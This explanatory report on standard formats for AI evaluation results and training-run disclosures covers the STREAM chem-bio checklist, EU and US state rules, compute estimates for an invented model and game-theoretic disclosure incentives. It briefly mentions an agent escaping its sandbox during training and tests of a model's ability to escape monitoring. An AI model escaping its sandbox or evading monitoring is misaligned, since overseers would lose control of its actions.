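5. **Metric:** accuracy

The claim concerns one part of one version of the test. To compare GPT-5 with another model, a reader can look for a score with the same path.

Evaluation Cards takes its results from Every Eval Ever and adds automatically generated descriptions of the benchmarks. Its designers first reviewed 52 papers, from which they extracted 730 recommendations. They left out steps that seldom leave a trace in publications, such as trial runs, because evaluators would have had to fill in those fields by hand. Software then calculates four signals for the reader:

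| Signal | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings are present, and which are missing | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description the benchmark has | Counts fields without judging their quality |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Relies on evaluators to state their relationship to the developer |
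| Comparability | Whether scores for the same path differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ | Ignores sampling error |

For the two Larch-2 records, the comparability signal would flag the 13-point difference and list the maximum output as a differing setting. The site has a research view with this detail and a summary view in plain language. Where the research view lists a missing temperature, the summary has a note that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. The summary does not grade developers or give them a pass mark.

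The median benchmark in the audit had 10.7% of its description filled in. Scores were almost always present, but intended uses and known limitations were usually missing. A format can show these gaps, but somebody still has to write the missing text. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever, lets readers report a wrong or missing number with a source and keeps a history of corrections.

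### A checklist for dangerous capabilities

Settings and scores are not enough for a reader who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, research, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

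- the threat that the test addresses, and which results would suggest or rule out a dangerous capability
- the construction of the test, including the number of questions, the answer format and the grading
- the version of the model, its active safeguards and the methods used to get its best performance
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- a comparison with human experts or another suitable baseline
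- the developer's conclusions, and the evidence that would have changed them

The checklist scores only the report, so a clear description of a bad test could receive full marks. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that already published a lot. Of 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report met 16 in part or in full. Eight of those 16 had a full mark somewhere, and no report met the other seven. (The total is below 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.)

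The reports scored lower on individual tests than this combined result suggests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

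Each company also left out information that another included. All three used versions of the virology test. The Gemini report was the only one to give confidence intervals for it, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. Across its six chemical and biological tests, the report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead of them on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, which is much more worrying than a modest gain over the previous version.

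One of those added comparisons has the same fault as the o3 result. The human experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues say so in a note, but a reader who sees only the chart could easily miss it.

Two of the three researchers graded most of the tests independently, and all three then settled their disagreements. They let the companies respond before finalising the grades. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people could apply its criteria differently. Nobody seems to have published a similar assessment of later reports, so the results are a poor guide to current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had been getting more detailed.

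Parts of STREAM would fit easily into a schema. Software can check that a report gives the number of questions, the answer format, the exact version of the model and the number of runs, but not whether a developer has described a threat clearly or explained its conclusions well. A common format would probably need mandatory fields for the facts that software can check and space for written explanations that a human reader would assess.

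### Government guidance

In early 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US national standards agency NIST, published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST asked for comments by 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which gives the aim as validity, transparency and reproducibility. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

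Other governments' institutes are working on the same problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state a test's purpose and the context it is meant to inform, and to document the metrics, datasets and procedures. A schema built around scores can easily leave out the purpose, but the ARC-AGI-3 dispute was largely about which purpose the test should serve.

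A best-practice document from an international network of government institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated tests but leaves out the interpretation of results and tests designed specifically for agents. It refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 and other guides for the further questions agents raise, such as reliability and scaffold design.

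## What would a standard report of a training run contain?

Formats such as Every Eval Ever identify the model tested but record little about how its developer made it. A report of the training run would let a regulator check whether the model crosses a legal threshold, and let a researcher investigate whether a better score came from more computation or better methods.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe their current and upcoming training runs, including the computation used, how they collect and filter data, and the goals that training rewards. Only governments would receive these details, some of which are commercially sensitive. Independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, as would other developers who shared their own.

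### Candidate fields

| Field | What the developer would state | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Total operations and the method of counting them | Whether the model crosses a legal threshold |
| Hardware and duration | Type and number of chips, days of use, share of peak speed reached | Whether the computation figure is plausible |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, and whether they include cooling | How much electricity the run needed |
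| Data sources | Amount and origin of the data, including data from other models | Whether the data may include copyrighted work, personal details or test questions |
| Parameters | Total and active numbers | How costly the model is to run |
| Training stages | Methods used in each stage, with the computation for each | Where the model's abilities may have come from |
| Loss curve | Error in predicting a fixed text, for successive models or during one run | Whether pre-training is improving |
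| Unplanned events | Crashes, restarts, security breaches and unexpected model behaviour | How well the developer controlled the run |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the active count can be much smaller than the total.

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 shows that a developer can fill in many of these fields. The largest model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The paper reports that training used up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and reached 38 to 43% of their peak speed. It also reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them due to hardware.

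The field for unplanned events would need categories, because a safety regulator would care much less about a broken chip than about an agent that escaped its sandbox during training. Without categories, the regulator could miss a serious event in a long list of hardware faults.

### Counting the operations in Larch-2

Suppose that Larch-2, the invented model in the previous section, has 200 billion active parameters, and that its developer pre-trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of the computation is:

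C = 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. To predict a token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Larch-2 this gives:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

N has to be the number of active parameters. If Larch-2 had 2 trillion parameters in total, a reader who used that number would get 1.8 × 10^26 operations and wrongly conclude that pre-training alone exceeded California's threshold of 10^26.

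The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

Running at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second in total. Pre-training then takes 2.25 million seconds, or about 26 days. If the report gave the same duration but only 5,000 chips, those chips would have had to run at 160% of their peak speed, so at least one of the figures would be wrong.

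The hardware figures also give a rough estimate of energy use. The 26 days of pre-training come to 12.5 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, pre-training uses about 17,500 megawatt-hours.

Suppose the developer then spends another 9 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. The total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. At the same speed, this stage would take about 130 days, so a report that covered only the 26 days of pre-training would omit five sixths of the computation.

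Five times as much reinforcement learning as pre-training is a lot, but developers have been moving in that direction. A forum comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used almost as much reinforcement learning as pre-training.

### What belongs in the total?

Everyone could agree on these formulas and still get different totals for Larch-2, depending on which work they included.

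| What the developer counts | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus parameter updates in reinforcement learning | 8.55 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus the model's attempts at tasks | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Plus the production of synthetic data | 1.18 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Plus an abandoned run | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |

The second row leaves out the operations the model used to generate its attempts. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, so if the developer trains on each attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the 9 × 10^25 operations. A developer that counted only the training updates would stay below the threshold.

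**Synthetic data** is text that another model wrote for use in training. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Generating them would take about 10^25 operations (2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12), more than half as many as Larch-2's pre-training. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes generating synthetic data in total compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

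Failed runs are harder to classify. If the developer trained for ten days, found a fault and started again from scratch, the first attempt would have used about 7 × 10^24 operations. Those operations would not have affected the final parameters, although the developer may have learned from the failure. Neither the recital nor California's definition mentions abandoned runs. In its 2024 report on the V3 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

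**Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose Larch-2's developer uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^24 operations and training takes 3 × 10^24. The total of 7 × 10^24 is below California's threshold and the EU's lower one of 10^25, though the small model may have acquired much of Larch-2's ability. If the developer also had to count the operations used to train Larch-2, the total would be above both thresholds.

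New York's legislature tried to deal with this case in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computation used to make the copy cost more than $5 million.

**Later training** can push a model over a threshold after its release. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 1.2 × 10^25 in updates, California's definition counts both, so the updated model is above 10^26. The EU has a separate rule for other companies that modify a model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For Larch-2, a third is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, counting pre-training and reinforcement learning.

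The same guidelines describe both the parameter method and the hardware method, and allow an estimate that the provider believes is accurate within 30%. This is enough to show that Larch-2 passed 10^25. But 30% either side of 1.08 × 10^26 is a range of about 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so the estimate would not show whether the model was above California's threshold. A standard report should therefore list the computation for each stage separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule they need.

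### What the EU requires

Of the three main legal regimes, the EU's covers the most fields. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what the provider of a general-purpose model must document, including the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, the computation used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. The duty took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

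These documents are not public. The provider keeps them up to date and gives them to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of information, which includes the number of parameters. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that figure or the provider learns that it will. Larch-2 would pass 10^25 operations about two weeks into pre-training, but the developer could predict this from its plans and might have to notify the Commission before the run began.

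A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns Annex XI into a form. The Model Documentation Form has fields for training time in calendar days or chip-days, computation in operations, and energy in megawatt-hours, and for how the provider measured or estimated the last two. It also marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. This is the closest existing official document to a standard training report.

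For models with systemic risk, the Code adds a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office before release. It describes the model's architecture, capabilities, training method and data, the risks and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing the model. Developers that sign the Code must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The report is mostly written argument, like the parts of STREAM that need a human reader.

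Every provider must publish a summary of its training data on the Commission's template. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and most providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Providers give the size of the dataset only as a broad range. Larch-2's 15 trillion tokens would fall under "more than 10 trillion", as would 50 trillion, so nobody could calculate 6ND from the summary.

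In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, not to change Annex XI.

### What California and New York require

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models based on how much computation was used to train them, but doesn't require developers to report that amount. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also include the risk summaries described earlier. None of these items describes how the developer trained the model.

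The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are confidential.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. California does not require any of these developers to publish how much computation they used.

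Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference for reporting is a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Field | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
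|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Authorities, on request | Used as a threshold only | Used as a threshold only |
| Hardware and duration | Training time, to authorities on request | Not required | Not required |
| Energy | Authorities, on request | Not required | Not required |
| Data sources | Public summary; details to authorities on request | Public summary under AB 2013 | Not required |
| Parameters | Authorities on request, and downstream companies | Not required | Not required |
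| Training stages | Authorities, on request | Not required | Not required |
| Loss curve | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Unplanned events | Serious incidents, to the AI Office, for models with systemic risk | Critical safety incidents, to the state | Safety incidents, to the state |

The American states' laws address the risks of a finished model, so it is reasonable that they leave out most of the training run. But the omission makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model crosses the threshold. If Larch-2's developer had stopped reinforcement learning at 8 × 10^25 operations, the total would have been 9.8 × 10^25, below the threshold. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report, and the public would have had no figure for checking whether the model was exempt.

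The federal government once planned to collect such figures. As Kolt and colleagues explain, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on training above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

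### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Few of the largest developers have since published anything as detailed as Meta's account of Llama 3.1.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tracks this kind of disclosure with 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data and compute, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

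The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much the companies changed, because the researchers added new indicators that year and included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. IBM's score is more useful evidence. It shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable models.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes post-training, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

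On that count, most of this year's Claude models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still have to report on any model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its strongest models may well be above it. A standard report on each model would have shown whether it passed the threshold, which a legislator who chose that number to capture the frontier would want to know.

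The thread also shows how much an outsider has to guess when a developer gives only an upper limit. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers. After Anthropic's statement, he suggested that the company had used 16-bit numbers and a smaller model. On most chips an 8-bit operation takes about half as long as a 16-bit one, but each adds one to a simple count. Nesov also thought that some of the models might have been made by training earlier ones further or by distillation. If so, their totals depend on whether Anthropic counted the earlier model's training. A report would therefore need fields for the number format and the parent model.

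Anthropic has also published company-wide figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computation between uses. A company-wide breakdown can include the experiments and failed attempts that preceded a training run, which a report on that run alone would leave out.

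Auditors sometimes see more than they can publish. METR, which tests AI models, notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A standard format could at least list the redacted fields, so that readers would know the figures existed and an auditor had seen them.

### OpenAI's loss record

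On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, although no law requires this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pre-training loss as a measure for comparing developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

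Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the published figure is the average over a whole text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

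If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.69, and at 0.25 it is about 1.39. OpenAI calls the average loss per token "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of the perplexity figure in the previous section.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to giving the correct token 37% every time, and a loss of 0.76 to giving it 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

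OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra and Denain could therefore fit a line with one bend to the published points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

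Because the figures in the series are comparable, METR could estimate the acceleration without access to the models or to OpenAI's code, and anyone who doubts the result can draw a different line through the same points. Radar Digital reports that METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, so it is more certain that there was a speed-up than that it was sevenfold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises some doubts about the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. But the change came well before February 2026, so it is unlikely to explain the bend in the curve. OpenAI also admits that the amount of held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve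 might be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

The record leaves out computation as well. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, a reader can't tell whether loss fell faster because OpenAI used more computation or because it found better methods. This matters to regulators because a limit on computation would do much less to slow progress that came from better methods.

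Loss also covers only one stage of training. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 could do far more. Radar Digital gives a similar example from Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, although the evaluators used different settings for some models.

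Capability indices did not speed up as sharply in 2026 as the loss record did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that differences in how well models use additional output explain the gap.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to basing a development limit on it. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and AI's role in developing its successors.

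The two companies' loss curves can't be compared on one chart. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the curves' shapes are comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. The perplexities of Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B had the same problem.

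A standard loss field would need to report error per character or byte, because token counts depend on the tokenizer, and every developer would have to use the same text. OpenAI could use its private code because outsiders had not seen it, but for the same reason no other developer can run the test. A public text would soon end up in training data, and a model that had memorised it would have a misleadingly low loss. A private text held by an auditor is probably the most practical choice. It should include enough ordinary prose as well as code, since a model can improve at predicting one without improving as much at the other.

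## Would AI developers and auditors have reason to adopt a common format?

OpenAI and Anthropic could have published their loss curves in the same unit without revealing much more about their models, but publishing the computation behind each point would have given competitors new information. A developer considering a common format therefore has to decide whether to present the facts it already publishes in the same way as everyone else, and whether to publish more of them. Shipping carriers mostly faced the first decision, since anyone could measure a Sea-Land container.

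### Two carriers choose a size

Suppose two carriers, Red and Blue, own containers of different sizes. Each gains 3 if both use its own size, 2 if both use its rival's, and 1 if they use different sizes. Red's gain comes first in each cell.

| | Blue uses Red's size | Blue uses its own size |
|---|---|---|
| **Red uses its own size** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Red uses Blue's size** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

The carriers may argue for years about which size to share, but once they share either one, neither has a reason to switch. When both use Red's size, Blue's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it went back to its own boxes, and Red's payoff would drop from 3 to 1 if it adopted Blue's.

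The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. If Blue could earn 2.5 with its own boxes while Red used different ones, Blue would stay outside the standard, much as Sea-Land did while the Defense Department was paying for 35-foot containers. A third size that neither carrier owned would also be stable, as long as sharing it was worth more than 1 to each.

Developers that agree on field names and units for facts they already publish are in a similar position, with less at stake. A developer whose format isn't chosen has to write a converter, whereas a shipping line had to replace ships. Having its own format chosen doesn't gain a developer much either, because most of the benefit goes to readers. If a shared layout raises a developer's gain from 1 to 1.1, it has no reason to resist the layout, but little reason to send engineers to years of meetings.

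### Two developers choose how much to disclose

Suppose two developers each choose either full disclosure, which includes test settings, disappointing results and the amount of computation used in training, or partial disclosure, which includes only what they want to report.

| | Second developer: full | Second developer: partial |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer: full** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First developer: partial** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

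If two developers both disclose fully, each gets a payoff of 2, because customers trust them more and each can learn from the other's safety work. If only one discloses fully, it gets 0, while its rival, which learns from the report and reveals little in return, gets 3.

Each developer does better by disclosing partially, since its payoff is 3 instead of 2 if the other discloses fully, and 1 instead of 0 if the other discloses partially. Both therefore disclose partially and get 1, although both would get 2 if they disclosed fully. Full disclosure becomes the better choice only if consequences such as fines or lost sales reduce the payoff from partial disclosure by more than 1.

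These numbers are also illustrative, and several things could change them. A developer with demanding customers and few secrets might gain more than 3 from full disclosure, so it would disclose no matter what its rivals did. IBM, which scored 95 on the transparency index, may be in that position.

Repeated releases also give developers a reason to disclose fully. Suppose each developer does so at every release until the other stops, then never discloses fully again. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 at that release and loses 1 at every later one. If it values each release at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d* / (1 − *d*), which is more than 1 when *d* is above one half. A developer that cares about its next few models would then keep disclosing.

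An arrangement in which two developers share reports works only if each notices when the other stops. A common format would help, because a blank in a required field is much easier to spot than a missing paragraph in a long model report. Agreeing on a format can therefore make it easier for both to keep publishing. This is harder to sustain with more than two developers, since a newcomer with no reputation to lose can read everyone's reports and publish nothing.

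Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. If a developer that holds back while the other discloses fully gets 1.5 instead of 3, full disclosure by both becomes stable. Partial disclosure by both also remains stable, because a developer that switches to full disclosure alone still gets 0. Kolt and colleagues therefore also suggest that developers commit together in advance and pay a bond, which they get back in instalments if they take part in good faith.

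This kind of reciprocity works for a confidential exchange between companies but not for a public report, which rivals can read without contributing anything.

### Why silence might count against a developer

If an older argument in economics is right, the second table is too pessimistic, because buyers will punish partial disclosure even without a regulator. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box and cannot lie about the number, but may say as little as he likes.

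If a box's label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the exact number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist, as long as customers are rational. Milgrom (1981) similarly concludes in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

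If AI developers' scores on a safety test ranged evenly from 0 to 100, and customers at first assumed that a developer that didn't publish its score had an average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The rest would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and this would continue until only a developer with a score of zero had no reason to publish. A law against lying would then be enough to get developers to disclose their scores, without a law requiring it.

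A modest drawback to publishing stops the process early. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would, every developer scoring below 20 stays silent. A developer scoring exactly 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 10, the average score of the silent developers.

Disclosure suffers more when customers don't know whether a result exists. Suppose that publishing is free but half the developers never ran the test and cannot prove it. Customers can't distinguish them from developers that ran it and did badly. Developers that scored below about 41 now do better by staying silent, because customers will treat every silent developer as if it had scored 41. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reports that the research following Grossman and Milgrom commonly finds that full disclosure breaks down when buyers don't know how much evidence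 the seller has and the seller cannot prove that it has none. A format could reduce the problem by including a "test not run" field, if false entries carried a penalty.

Grossman also assumed that claims are easy to check and explain. His counterexample is a doctor who would have to give a patient four years of medical training to convey how much he knows about ulcers. Many readers of model reports are like that patient. A customer who doesn't know what temperature means will not think less of a developer for leaving it out.

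Investors also do not seem to have assumed the worst about developers that disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls OpenAI the most valuable private company in the world, even though OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in that edition. Some of that drop may be due to the new indicators, but it is hard to see any sign that investors penalized the company.

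### When the audience includes a rival

Another difficulty is that readers interpret a high score on a hacking test differently, whereas anyone who might buy a box of apples would be glad to find more apples in it. A customer may conclude that the model is capable, a regulator may conclude that it is dangerous, and a competitor may speed up its own development.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the last of these. A laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests the laboratory is making progress, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose if the rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often.

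The following numbers satisfy Ding's equations:

- A warning is worth 2 to the laboratory.
- A rival's acceleration costs an advanced laboratory 2 and a less advanced one 1.
- The cost of preparing a warning varies evenly between 0 and 10.
- Of the laboratories with a dangerous finding, 60% are advanced.
- The rival gains from speeding up only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 50%.

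In equilibrium, advanced laboratories issue a warning in 10% of cases and other laboratories in 15%, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning from 2 to 3, the warning rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, and the rival speeds up after three quarters of warnings. In both cases, half of the laboratories that warn are advanced, so an observer who studied only the published warnings would not see that the rival speeds up more often.

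This model is theoretical, and there is little evidence that rivals behave this way. Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", but public records don't show whether it changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics is a better example of a rival reacting to news. By its own account, OpenAI began that work within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

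If Ding is right about the direction of the effect, voluntary reporting will be weakest among the developers whose reports readers most want. The model also gives some support for splitting a format into public and restricted fields, because adding a narrower confidential channel reduces the pursuit that each public warning provokes.

### What developers stand to lose

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, list four obstacles for developers: exposure of intellectual property, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors will not join in. The second table shows the situation behind the last obstacle.

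**Trade secrets** matter most for training, and some companies now reveal less about it than they used to. Wan and colleagues give the example of AI21 Labs, which disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. Its earlier disclosure suggests that it could have collected the figures.

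Liability is a bigger concern when reporting tests than when reporting training, because a developer that records a model's success at a dangerous task may be creating evidence for a later lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators protect companies from liability arising from participation in the reporting scheme. They also suggest removing developers' names from some damaging reports before other companies see them. That could work for shared lessons about accidents, but a customer choosing between two models needs to know who developed them.

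Security is a valid reason to withhold some details, such as an unpatched vulnerability or a method that defeats a model's safeguards. It is also a convenient excuse, because outsiders can't judge whether details they haven't seen needed to be withheld. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the harness, tools, budget, methods and validity checks, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". If the developer alone decides what falls under this exception, it can leave any field blank.

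Developers can choose test conditions that flatter their models, which gives them a reason to resist a common format even if it adds no new facts about the model itself. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A developer advertising its model's ability would prefer the larger budget, but the smaller one gives a more reassuring result on a test of dangerous capabilities. A common format that reports the budget beside the score reduces the advantage of choosing a flattering one.

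OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. It argues that customers use the models this way and that a simpler harness can hide what the models can do. Both points are fair, but the request also benefits OpenAI by making its own product part of the normal test. Even if every evaluator agreed, reports would still need to name the harness.

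### What they stand to gain

The clearest gain from a common format is less duplicated work. A developer may have to give similar facts to the EU's AI Office, an American state, a corporate customer and an auditor, each with its own questions. If all of them accepted one record, the developer could prepare it once.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts shared software projects, announced the Appia Foundation to write specifications for assessing AI systems. Once a developer has shown that its model meets a requirement, companies that build on the model should be able to reuse the evidence instead of repeating the assessment. The initial members included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and industrial customers such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, but not Anthropic or Meta.

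OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives "clearer and more reusable evidence" as a reason for taking part. The company's interest in reuse is plausible, because many customers ask a large developer the same questions. But joining a foundation costs a large company very little, and membership does not commit it to fill in any particular field.

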